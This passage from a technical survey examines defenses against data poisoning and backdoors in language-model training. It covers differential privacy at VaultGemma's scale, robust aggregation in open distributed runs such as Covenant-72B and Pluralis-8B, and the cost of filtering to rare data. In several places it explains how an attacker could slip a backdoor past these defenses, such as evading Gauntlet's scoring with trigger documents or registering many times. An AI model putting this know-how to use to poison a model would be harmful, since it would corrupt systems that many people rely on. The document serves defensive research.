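The test favored the defense. Razmi and colleagues trained only a small classifier, using features from a frozen network trained on other data. They also chose the largest ε_p that kept attack success within 1%, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. The effect of the clipping limit depended on the optimizer and the learning rate. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a network trained with a low learning rate, a tight limit and heavy noise can learn a conspicuous trigger while learning little about ordinary images.

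Overall, the most effective defense tested was a vote among 200 models trained on separate parts of the data, which required a minimum number of votes and added no privacy noise. This also suggests that privacy itself isn't what stops backdoors.

### VaultGemma and the cost at scale

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, shows what private training requires. Google used DP-SGD throughout pretraining. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and a noise multiplier of 0.614.

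Such large batches are necessary because the noise affects every parameter. For d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about νC√d/B. With a batch of 1,024, the noise would have a length of 19C, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than C. With VaultGemma's batch, the noise has a length of about 0.04C. In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise using a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training.

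VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, from a dataset of 13 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the same computation could train a model with about 50 billion parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 (an ordinary Google model of the same size) and GPT-2 (from 2019). The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which uses FactScore, the percentage of claims in a model's text that a reference source supports.

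| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma averages 43.5 across all seven benchmarks in the VaultGemma Team's comparison, and Gemma 3 averages 58.0. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses an older design and training recipe. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which fits how private training works. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. The same limit can harm small groups more than large ones.

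VaultGemma's formal guarantee is weak against poisoned data. It has ε_p ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and copies count separately. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contain about 420,000 tokens and would fill at least 410 sequences. For that many sequences, the guarantee would allow the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of at least e^820.

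A rough but more realistic calculation suggests that VaultGemma's noise could hide a few dozen poisoned sequences but might not hide several hundred. Training used each sequence about four times on average, so 410 poisoned sequences could contribute a total pull of up to about 1,670C in one direction. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614C·√100,000, or about 194C. If every poisoned gradient reached the limit and lined up perfectly, the pull from 410 sequences would equal 8.6 standard deviations of the noise, and the pull from 48 would equal one. Real poisoned gradients would not line up so well, and the calculation ignores the optimizer and any opposing pull from clean data.

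The VaultGemma Team looked for memorized training text and detected none, but did not test the model against poisoning. VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model pretrained this way. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) cites it as proof that private training works at production scale.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that makes a language model memorize private records the attacker has never seen, so that the attacker can extract them later. The attack worked even with differential privacy, at noise levels low enough to keep the model useful. The most successful version extracted up to 100% of the targeted records. In that version the attacker tampers with the model directly, and limiting each training example's gradient does not protect against this.

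## Robust aggregation among untrusted participants

Per-example clipping protects a model only if whoever computes the gradients applies it, which is uncertain when volunteers or separate organizations train a model together on their own machines. In each round, every participant starts from the same parameters, trains on its share of the data and sends an update, which is either an averaged gradient or the total change in its copy of the model. The training program averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. A dishonest participant can skip the training and send any vector, and if it knows the other updates, it can choose a vector that sets the average to any value it wants.

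Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule under which a dishonest minority has limited effect.

### Five updates, one of them false

Suppose a model has two parameters and five participants. Four send honest updates of (0, 2), (2, 1), (3, 5) and (3, 4), which have a mean of (2, 3). The fifth sends (22, −12).

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end. The geometric median minimizes the total distance to all five updates. Krum, a method from 2017, returns one of the updates unchanged. With n participants, of whom m may be dishonest, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbors and picks the one with the lowest score. Here each update has two such neighbors, and the scores are 18, 15, 18, 11 and 1,186, so Krum returns (3, 4).

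| Method | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (6, 0) | 5.00 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 1.41 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 2.33) | 0.94 |
| Geometric median | (2.71, 3.10) | 0.72 |
| Krum | (3, 4) | 1.41 |

If the attacker moves the false update farther away along the line from the geometric median, only the plain average changes.

The trimmed mean keeps each coordinate of the result between the lowest and highest honest values. Any value above the highest honest one must come from one of the at most m dishonest participants, so dropping the m highest values removes all of these. Dropping the m lowest values does the same at the low end. The coordinate-wise median has the same property as long as fewer than half of the participants are dishonest.

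If every honest update lies within a distance r of some center and a share f of the participants is dishonest, the geometric median of the updates lies within 2r(1 − f)/(1 − 2f) of that center. This bound is 2.67r when f is 20%.

Krum needs at least 2m + 3 participants. With five participants, one of them an attacker, Krum can return a false update only if that update is at least as close to some honest update as the two most distant honest updates are to each other. The attacker can still do harm within this limit. If the fifth participant sends (3, 4.5), that update scores 0.5, the lowest of the five, so Krum returns it. It is 1.8 from the honest mean, while the plain average of all five updates is only 0.36 away.

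### Many parameters and different data

All these guarantees depend on the distance between honest updates, which is large when there are many parameters. If each of d parameters has independent noise with standard deviation σ, an honest update typically lies σ√d from the mean and σ√(2d) from another honest update. A false update can lie almost σ√d from the mean, in any direction the attacker chooses, and still be closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another, in which case Krum returns it. Even with no attacker, Krum's result is off by about σ√d, because Krum returns a single update instead of averaging out the noise.

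The other three methods have a similar weakness. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives their worst-case error as about √d times the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction those updates vary most, with d being the number of model parameters. For BERT, which has about 134 million parameters, √d is about 11,600.

Robust aggregation is harder when honest participants have different data. Suppose three participants have only English text and send an update of 0 for some parameter, while two also have Finnish text and send 5. The mean is 2 but the median is 0, so a model that uses the median learns nothing from the Finnish text through that parameter. Krum would tend to select an update from the English group.

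Larger batches help only when all participants' data comes from the same source, because the honest updates then move closer together and leave an attacker less room. When the sources differ, the honest updates stay apart however large the batches are, so error bounds stated in terms of their spread stay large even if those bounds do not depend on d.

### A filter that runs in nearly linear time

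The filter algorithm avoids the factor √d, but its running time grows at least with the square of d, which is impractical for a neural network. Lee and colleagues designed a faster version, RandEigen, whose running time is proportional to the number of updates times d, apart from logarithmic factors. It works as follows:

1. Project every update onto a small number of random directions, proportional to log d. This roughly preserves the distances between updates.
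2. Find the direction in which the projected updates vary most.
3. Remove each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean in that direction. The farthest one always goes.
4. Repeat until the largest variance stops changing, the number of rounds reaches 2fn, or about 5fn updates are gone. Then average the original updates that remain.

Unlike earlier filters, RandEigen does not need to know how much clean updates normally vary. For f up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the result and the honest mean is at most

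√20 · (2/f + 2) · σ_max

where σ_max is the standard deviation of the honest updates in their most variable direction. The factor in front of σ_max is 116 when f is 1/12 and 903 when f is 1%. It grows as attackers become rarer, though the problem should then become easier, and the unavoidable error for 1% contamination is only of order 0.1σ_max. The bound does not contain d, but σ_max can depend on d when there are few participants. For 100 honest updates with 262,144 parameters and equal independent noise in each, σ_max is about 52 times the noise in a single parameter.

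RandEigen performed much better in experiments than the bound suggests. In the main tests, 100 simulated participants trained small image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters, and 20 participants fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Twenty percent of the participants were dishonest, which is more than the theorem allows. The next table compares RandEigen with a plain average and an earlier filter.

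| Model and attack | Measure | Plain average | Earlier filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, no attack | Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Digit classifier, HiDRA | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Digit classifier, targeted attack | Attack success | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| BERT, no attack | Accuracy | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| BERT, HiDRA | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
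| BERT, backdoor | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no attack. It took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with more than 30 for the earlier filter.

HiDRA attacks earlier filters that, to save time, split each update into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filter each piece separately with a fixed cutoff. The attacker stays just below the cutoff in every piece, and the small errors add up. RandEigen uses neither pieces nor a fixed cutoff, so its success against HiDRA does not show how well it would resist an attack designed for RandEigen.

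Lee and colleagues point out that limiting how far each step can shift does not stop attacks that can succeed without shifting any single step by much. The poisoned gradients in their tests were clear outliers, but those of a backdoor that needs only a small pull at each step, such as one within the error that SEVER permits, would not stand out.

### Gauntlet and the first open training runs

Some developers now train language models with participants they have not vetted. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a run in which anyone could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters and earn cryptocurrency for useful updates. A system called Gauntlet decided which updates counted. Its validator, a program that checks participants' work, measures how much an update Δ improves the model:

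score = L(θ) − L(θ − bΔ)

Here L is the loss on a small random sample of training data and b is a small step size. Since scores vary a lot from round to round, Gauntlet turns them into a long-term rating of each participant. It also gives each participant its own training data and checks whether the participant's update reduces the loss more on that data than on other data. A participant who copies someone else's update should fail this test.

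In each round, the run used the updates of the 15 top-rated participants. Gauntlet scaled these to equal length, averaged them and kept only the sign of each coordinate. The validator could score only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates entered the average based only on their senders' earlier scores. Faster checks covered all 15 but tested only whether an update arrived on time, had the right format and came from an up-to-date copy of the model.

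Lidin and colleagues justify the scaling by assuming that participants train on similar data, so that honest updates have similar lengths. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty participants, but give no figures. Their controlled simulations covered two participants who were not attackers, one with twice the usual data and one whose model was three rounds out of date.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, again with open participation and Gauntlet. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, a participant trained on its own for 30 steps and then sent a compressed version of the change in its parameters. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates per round, and an average of 16.9 contributed to the model, with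 a maximum of 20. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU and 80.6% on HellaSwag, while LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% and 84.3%.

Covenant-72B scaled the updates relative to their median length and then took a plain average instead of a median or trimmed mean. The compression would make a coordinate-wise median almost useless because each participant sends only 64 of every 4,096 values and the rest count as zero. A parameter's median is therefore zero unless at least half of the participants send a value for it.

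### What scaling the updates guarantees

Suppose updates are scaled so that none is longer than C, and a fraction f of the R contributors are dishonest. As with per-example clipping, each update then contributes at most C/R to the average, so the dishonest ones together contribute at most fC. Replacing honest updates with dishonest ones can move the average by up to 2fC, because it also removes the honest contributions. If two of 20 contributors are attackers, f is 10% and their updates contribute at most 0.1C, however large they were before scaling.

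The limit restricts the length of each update, but attackers can still choose the direction of theirs. Suppose each of the 18 honest updates has length C, with a component of 0.3C in a shared direction and the rest random. The honest updates then contribute 0.27C to the average in the shared direction, and their random parts mostly cancel. Two attackers can add 0.1C in a different direction, which is over a third of the honest contribution. They can repeat this every round, and honest training does little to undo it if the loss on ordinary text barely changes in the attackers' direction.

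Gauntlet's score might not expose a participant that trains honestly on its assigned data but adds some documents with a trigger. Its update would improve the loss on ordinary text almost as much as an honest participant's, and the backdoor would not show up in a sample that lacks the trigger.

The 1.2-billion-parameter run had a weaker guarantee because it kept only the signs of the average. A small false contribution can flip a sign where the honest updates nearly cancel.

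These limits also depend on f staying small, but in an open run one person can register many times. Gauntlet discourages this by paying participants in proportion to the square of the gap between their score and the lowest score. Ten registrations that are each 1 point above the lowest score together earn a tenth as much as one that is 10 points above it. This deters people who want money, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may accept lower pay.

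### Pluralis-8B and models split between participants

The company Pluralis Research protected another open training run mainly by controlling who and what could join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. The model was too large for one card, so Pluralis divided its layers into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine one stage.

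Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join, but only 60 outside machines could take part at a time. Before admitting a machine, a server checked that it was running the unmodified software, then issued it a short-lived signed credential. Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing its credential. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, along with the machines that did the averaging.

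Every 20 steps, the machines with the same stage took a plain weighted average of 5% of its parameters, with each machine weighted by the number of examples it had processed. A machine whose altered software passed the admission check could send false parameters and overstate its number of examples. Avraham and colleagues tested what happens when machines drop out or respond too late, but not when they send false values.

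Attackers can also corrupt the outputs that pass from one stage to the next. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SENTINEL* that the usual robust aggregators do not apply there, because machines send activations forward and gradients back, and the receiving machine uses them directly instead of averaging them with others. Errors can also grow as they pass through the stages, so an honest machine in a later stage may look like the source.

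SENTINEL puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of past signals and measures how far each new signal is from it. It then applies a classical rule of Tukey's, flagging any distance that is too far from the median distance relative to the interquartile range. SENTINEL removes a machine after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. The method assumes that the first and last stages are honest, that fewer than half of the machines in any other stage are malicious, and that only honest machines take part during an initial period.

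In tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 machines, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that SENTINEL caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. They consider this acceptable because the weak attacks barely raised the loss. However, the attacks aimed to disrupt training rather than to plant a backdoor.

### The evidence from open runs

The next table compares the protection in the three open training runs.

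| Run | Training tokens | Method of combining updates | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-billion-parameter run | 100 to 200 billion (estimate) | Equal lengths, average, then signs | Gauntlet's scores and checks |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | Scaling to the median length, then average | Gauntlet's scores and checks |
| Pluralis-8B | 500 billion | Average weighted by examples processed | Admission checks, trusted first and last stages |

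Open training produced a working model in both runs, despite the checks and the unreliable participants. The 1.2-billion-parameter model matched a conventionally trained one on HellaSwag, at 51.0%. The loss of Pluralis-8B stayed slightly above that of a centralized run, which covered only the first 27,000 of Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps.

It is much less clear how much the checks protected the models, because none of the three runs included a controlled attack or a comparison run without the checks. If nobody attacked, a plain average might have worked equally well. In Covenant-72B, about 31% of submitted updates did not enter the average, but some were over the limit of 20, so the figure does not measure dishonesty.

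### Poison in the shared corpus

Robust aggregation protects against participants who send false updates. It does little about poison that honest participants find in their training data. The participants in Covenant-72B trained mostly on parts of the same collection of web text. Suppose a fraction ε of that text is poisoned and spread evenly. With g for the average clean gradient and p for the average poisoned one, each honest participant sends

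(1 − ε)g + εp + noise

A perfect aggregator recovers the mean of the honest updates, which still contains εp. Comparing participants does not help, since they all have the same error.

Poisoned documents that are very rare reach only a few participants, but they do not make those participants' updates stand out. In each round of Covenant-72B, a participant processed 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the run lasted about 5,500 rounds. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, most rounds would have none. When a participant received one, its effect on the update would be mixed with that of thousands of clean sequences, so a filter would have no basis for removing the update.

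Even a median would not remove this small effect. If every participant's value for a parameter shifts by a small amount δ, the median also shifts by δ. When the n participants are interchangeable, a shift of δ by one of them therefore moves the median by δ/n on average, the same amount it moves the mean.

An aggregator can filter poisoned data if it compares examples or small batches instead of participants. Lee and colleagues also tested RandEigen in centralized training on handwritten digits, where it reduced the success rates of two data poisoning attacks from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%. In an open run, each participant would have to do this filtering on its own machine, before averaging its gradients into one update. Honest participants could do so, but since participants receive only each other's averaged updates, they could not easily check whether others had done the filtering.

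## What down-weighting costs on rare but correct data

Filtering individual examples can remove poison that robust aggregation leaves in, but it also removes correct data. Suppose a training set has a million examples. A trimmed loss cuts the 20,000 with the highest losses, and 8,000 of these are mislabeled. The other 12,000 are correct. A model usually has higher losses on unfamiliar examples, so assume the worst case, in which every correct example it cuts is rare:

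| Group | Examples | Cut | Share of group cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Rare but correct | 50,000 | 12,000 | 24% |
| Common and correct | 940,000 | 0 | 0% |

The cut removes only 1.2% of all correct data, but almost a quarter of the rare group.

Average accuracy would barely show the damage. If accuracy on rare cases falls from 70% to 60%, and they make up 5% of the test data, the average falls by half a point. If removing the wrong labels also raises accuracy on common cases by 0.6 points, the average rises slightly. Some of this damage is unavoidable with heavy-tailed data, where even the best cutoff affects about as many clean values as there are bad ones.

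### Why examples seen once matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a learner may need examples that are not similar to any others in the data. In a training set of bird photographs, for instance, some combinations of species and pose appear only once. Feldman models the data as many separate kinds of example. The learner is not given the frequency of each kind, and for some kinds it cannot reliably predict the label without a training example. If it has only one, it has to memorize that example's label.

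With n training examples, a kind with a frequency of about 1/n is common enough to be worth learning. A far rarer kind is an outlier that will probably never matter. But either can appear exactly once in the training data, and the learner then has no way to tell which it is. Feldman proves that each such example the learner fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

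τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the unknown frequency of a kind, and τ₁ is its expected value once the kind has appeared exactly once.

For example, suppose 100 useful kinds of example have a frequency of 1/n each and 10,000 outlier kinds have a frequency of 1/(100n) each. In a large dataset, about 37 of the useful kinds and 99 of the outlier kinds appear exactly once. Most of these 136 examples are useless, but the 37 useful ones keep τ₁ at 0.28/n. A learner that memorizes all 136 does better than one that ignores them.

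Feldman also calculates the added error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these one-of-a-kind examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

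The argument extends to data with some wrong labels. If a kind of example appears only once, the learner should memorize its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though it will memorize some mistakes. If a kind has many examples, the learner can identify a wrong label from the others, and memorizing it can do harm. A high loss is therefore much better evidence of a mistake when the data contains many similar examples.

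### Removing the memorized examples

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to typical datasets. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images. Their memorization score is the probability that a network labels a training example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. To estimate this score for every example, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data.

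About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Some of the memorized images were outliers or mislabeled, but as a group they contributed more to test accuracy than random ones.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. The researchers then removed the influential images, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again:

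| Test images | Accuracy with all training data | Accuracy without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 affected images | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the drop in the average came from the affected images. Feldman and Zhang chose these images for their sensitivity, so a large drop is unsurprising. CIFAR-100 also contains near-duplicates, which make up most of the strongest pairs. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these weaker pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

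A developer cannot use a memorization score to decide which examples to keep. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that mislabeled examples and useful rare ones both score high. Only the useful rare ones improve predictions on other data, and a developer can measure that improvement only with test examples of the same rare kind.

### Unequal losses under clipping

Limiting an example's influence can have a similar effect to removing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained digit classifiers after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. They compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which remained common:

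| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise (DP-SGD) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% accuracy on the 8s. The 8s made up 0.9% of the training data, so in test data with the same mix, their 20-point loss would lower average accuracy by about 0.2 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the gap to the larger gradients of rare classes. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient of the 8s in a batch had length 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. This was partly because a batch contained only two or three 8s, so their gradients canceled less. But clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 shortens the longer ones more, and the noise then hides much of what remains.

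Similar gaps appeared for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and less common groups of species. Rarity was not the only cause, since reptiles, a relatively small class, did well even under private training.

Bounded losses such as generalized cross-entropy carry the same risk, because they give little weight to a label the model assigns low probability, whether the label is a mistake or is correct for an unfamiliar animal. Overall accuracy on a test set does not show how these losses affect rare kinds of animal.

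### Pruning text by perplexity

Perplexity-based pruning scores each piece of pretraining text with a reference model and keeps only text whose score falls within a chosen range. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this on 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed basic filters. Keeping the middle half of the range lowered the final model's perplexity on held-out web text by about 1% compared with using all the data. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity, which is the rule closest to a trimmed loss, did worst.

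*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) used a reference model with 125 million parameters to prune data for models with up to 3 billion. It tested two collections, the Pile, which has many specialized sources, and Dolma, which is mostly web text. The best rule kept the highest-perplexity half of the Pile and the middle half of Dolma. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Dolma test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives scores before and after pruning, where 0 is random guessing. Symbolic tasks include arithmetic and simple algorithms.

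| Study and data | Average | World knowledge | Symbolic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues, Pile | 18.6 → 20.7 | 21.8 → 25.8 | 4.9 → 2.9 |
| Ankner and colleagues, Dolma | 19.2 → 19.8 | 23.6 → 24.2 | 4.4 → 3.3 |
| Seo and colleagues, Dolma | 5.8 → 8.2 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 13.2 → 7.9 |

Pruning raised the average and the knowledge score each time, but lowered the symbolic score. Ankner and colleagues found that the symbolic score of a model with 1 billion parameters fell by less than 0.2, so the size of the loss varies.

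The likely cause is the loss of technical text. In the Pile, the shares of code from GitHub, scientific papers from arXiv and medical papers from PubMed Central each fell at least threefold. Since the collection also halved, at most about a sixth of the text from each source remained. The rule kept the text with the highest perplexity, so most of what it removed from these sources must have been easy to predict. A trimmed loss would have kept that text and removed the text that was hardest to predict, so which data is lost depends on the rule as well as on rarity.

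Other kinds of filter can also help. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

### When computing power is plentiful

The benefit of filtering may shrink as developers use more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Small models did best when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than with any of the filters if they trained for long enough. The paper measured average loss on three collections of English text, so the unfiltered models did not do better merely because the test contained the discarded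 material.

Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the loss of a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because the documents still showed which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on only the text kept by one standard filter once a run reaches about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs, and they extrapolated it from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to help when computing power is scarce. They also expect false statements to do harm at any scale, because a model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. The result therefore favors keeping rough but correct text, but does not show that a developer can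 safely keep poisoned text.

### Languages, dialects and rare facts

A filter that flags unusual documents can remove nearly all the text in a rare language. Seo and colleagues designed a faster alternative to perplexity filtering that flags documents with unusual word frequencies. They added Chinese encyclopedia articles to English text and set the filter to flag 10% of the mixture. When the Chinese text was 1% as large as the English text, the filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese text. Once the Chinese text was more than 20% as large, the filter flagged about 10% of it, the same as chance.

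Seo and colleagues consider it useful to flag text in a rare language, because a model cannot learn a language from very little text. But the filter responds to the language's share of the corpus, while learning also depends on the amount of text. The filter would flag a language that makes up 1% of their 6-billion-token English corpus, which is only 60 million tokens, but it would also flag one that makes up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, which is 100 billion.

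Filtering can also remove a disproportionate share of text in a dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak. The web corpus C4 has versions with and without a filter that removes documents containing blocked words. Based on the published counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that an automatic classifier had labeled as AAL.

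Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 gave AAL lower scores than mainstream English. The AAL texts were about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the texts were removed as intended, because the blocked-word filter caught many that native speakers considered offensive. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) similarly found that filters that reduced harmful content also made other groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented.

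The evidence on rare facts is mixed. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the paper on the Ling 2.0 language models, reports that their English web data is five times as large as FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered educational collection, and gives better results on knowledge benchmarks. The collections differ in more than size, so looser filtering may not be the only reason for the better results.

Filtering can also help with rare facts when it removes mostly bad examples. *RPDR* (2026) describes a system trained on synthetic examples to find documents that answer questions. Filtering these examples from 86,000 down to 22,000 improved its results for both rare and common subjects on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by how well known their subjects are.

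### Soft weights and separate cutoffs

A developer can protect rare data by reducing the weight of suspicious examples instead of deleting them. In the million-example case, suppose the 20,000 examples with the highest losses keep a quarter of their weight. The rare group then loses 18% of its total weight instead of 24%, but the mislabeled examples have as much influence as 4,000 ordinary ones, twice what they would have if the 20,000 were deleted.

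Clipping is a form of soft weighting, and without noise it lowered the score on the rare 8s by 4 points. Importance resampling, another form, randomly draws documents, favoring those that resemble a reference collection. In tests by Seo and colleagues, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 5.8 to 7.6 and lowered its symbolic score only from 13.2 to 12.7, compared with 7.9 under perplexity pruning. It is unclear whether the soft weights explain the smaller drop, because a classifier with a hard cutoff scored 11.9 on the same tasks and did better than resampling when the model was smaller.

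Developers can limit the damage more directly by setting a separate cutoff for each group. If they remove the highest-loss 2% of every group, the rare group loses no larger a share of its examples than the others. Seo and colleagues' results on a corpus of mostly code give this approach some support. Pruning that corpus by perplexity raised the average symbolic score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9.5 to 11.2, although pruning a mixed corpus had lowered it. For a 137-million-parameter model, pruning the mostly-code corpus lowered the score slightly, from 10.2 to 9.8.

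Groups are harder to define for dialects or rare facts. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check documents that the classifier had labeled as AAL. The speakers found features of the dialect in at most 45% of them at any level of confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Equal cutoffs also leave too many mistakes in a group with unusually noisy labels.

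These remedies can also protect poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents end up in their own group, a 2% cutoff removes only five of them. Giving rare examples extra weight also boosts poisoned examples that look rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that such reweighting also breaks the limit on each example's influence that DP-SGD relies on.

### Trusted references and human review

Trusted text can help a filter tell unusual data from bad data. Marion and colleagues got better results when they trained their reference model on Wikipedia instead of web text, though final perplexity improved by only 0.7%.

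A common method trains a classifier to distinguish trusted text from web text and keeps the web documents that look most like the trusted ones. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this does not protect everything in the trusted set. An ideal classifier ranks a document x by the ratio

p_trusted(x) / p_web(x)

Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of both the trusted set and the web, and another makes up 1% of the trusted set but only 0.01% of the web. The ratio of trusted share to web share is 1 for the first kind and 100 for the second, so a strict filter on this ratio keeps the rarer kind and drops the common one. A rare kind of text therefore benefits from the filter if the trusted set covers it well, but is dropped if the trusted set lacks it.

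As Nait Saada and colleagues made the filter stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but loss on the lowest-scoring tenth of the trusted set rose sharply. Models trained on data chosen by importance sampling, which is meant to reproduce the trusted set's mix, predicted the trusted text better but did not show the same gain on benchmarks.

Human reviewers can restore correct examples that a filter has flagged. In the million-example case, reviewers who judge 90% of the flagged examples correctly would wrongly delete 1,200 good ones, or 2.4% of the rare group, and restore 800 mislabeled ones. At one minute each, checking all 20,000 flagged examples would take 333 hours, which is practical for a fine-tuning dataset. If the filter flagged the same 2% of a corpus of 155 million documents, checking them would take about 52,000 hours.

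Reviewers also need a question they can answer consistently. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL rate texts and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 on whether a text contained features of the dialect, but only 0.19 on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce, and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Review is therefore better suited to deciding whether a text is genuine than whether it is acceptable.

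### Tests that reveal the loss

A developer can detect some of the damage by measuring loss on unfiltered held-out data. In experiments by Ankner and colleagues, pruning the Pile raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 13.7 to 15.6, but also raised its perplexity on unpruned text from 7.8 to 8.5. Some of that increase may come from worthless text that the model no longer predicts well. Measuring loss separately on code, scientific papers, each language and each dialect would show whether the model also predicts useful text less well.

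Tests of ability need the same breakdown. Programming and mathematics problems can reveal the loss of technical text, and PopQA can reveal the loss of facts about little-known subjects. Both models in a comparison should go through the same later training and generate text in the same way, because these steps can also hide rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common methods of generating text exclude improbable tokens, which may include the correct answer to a question about a rare fact.

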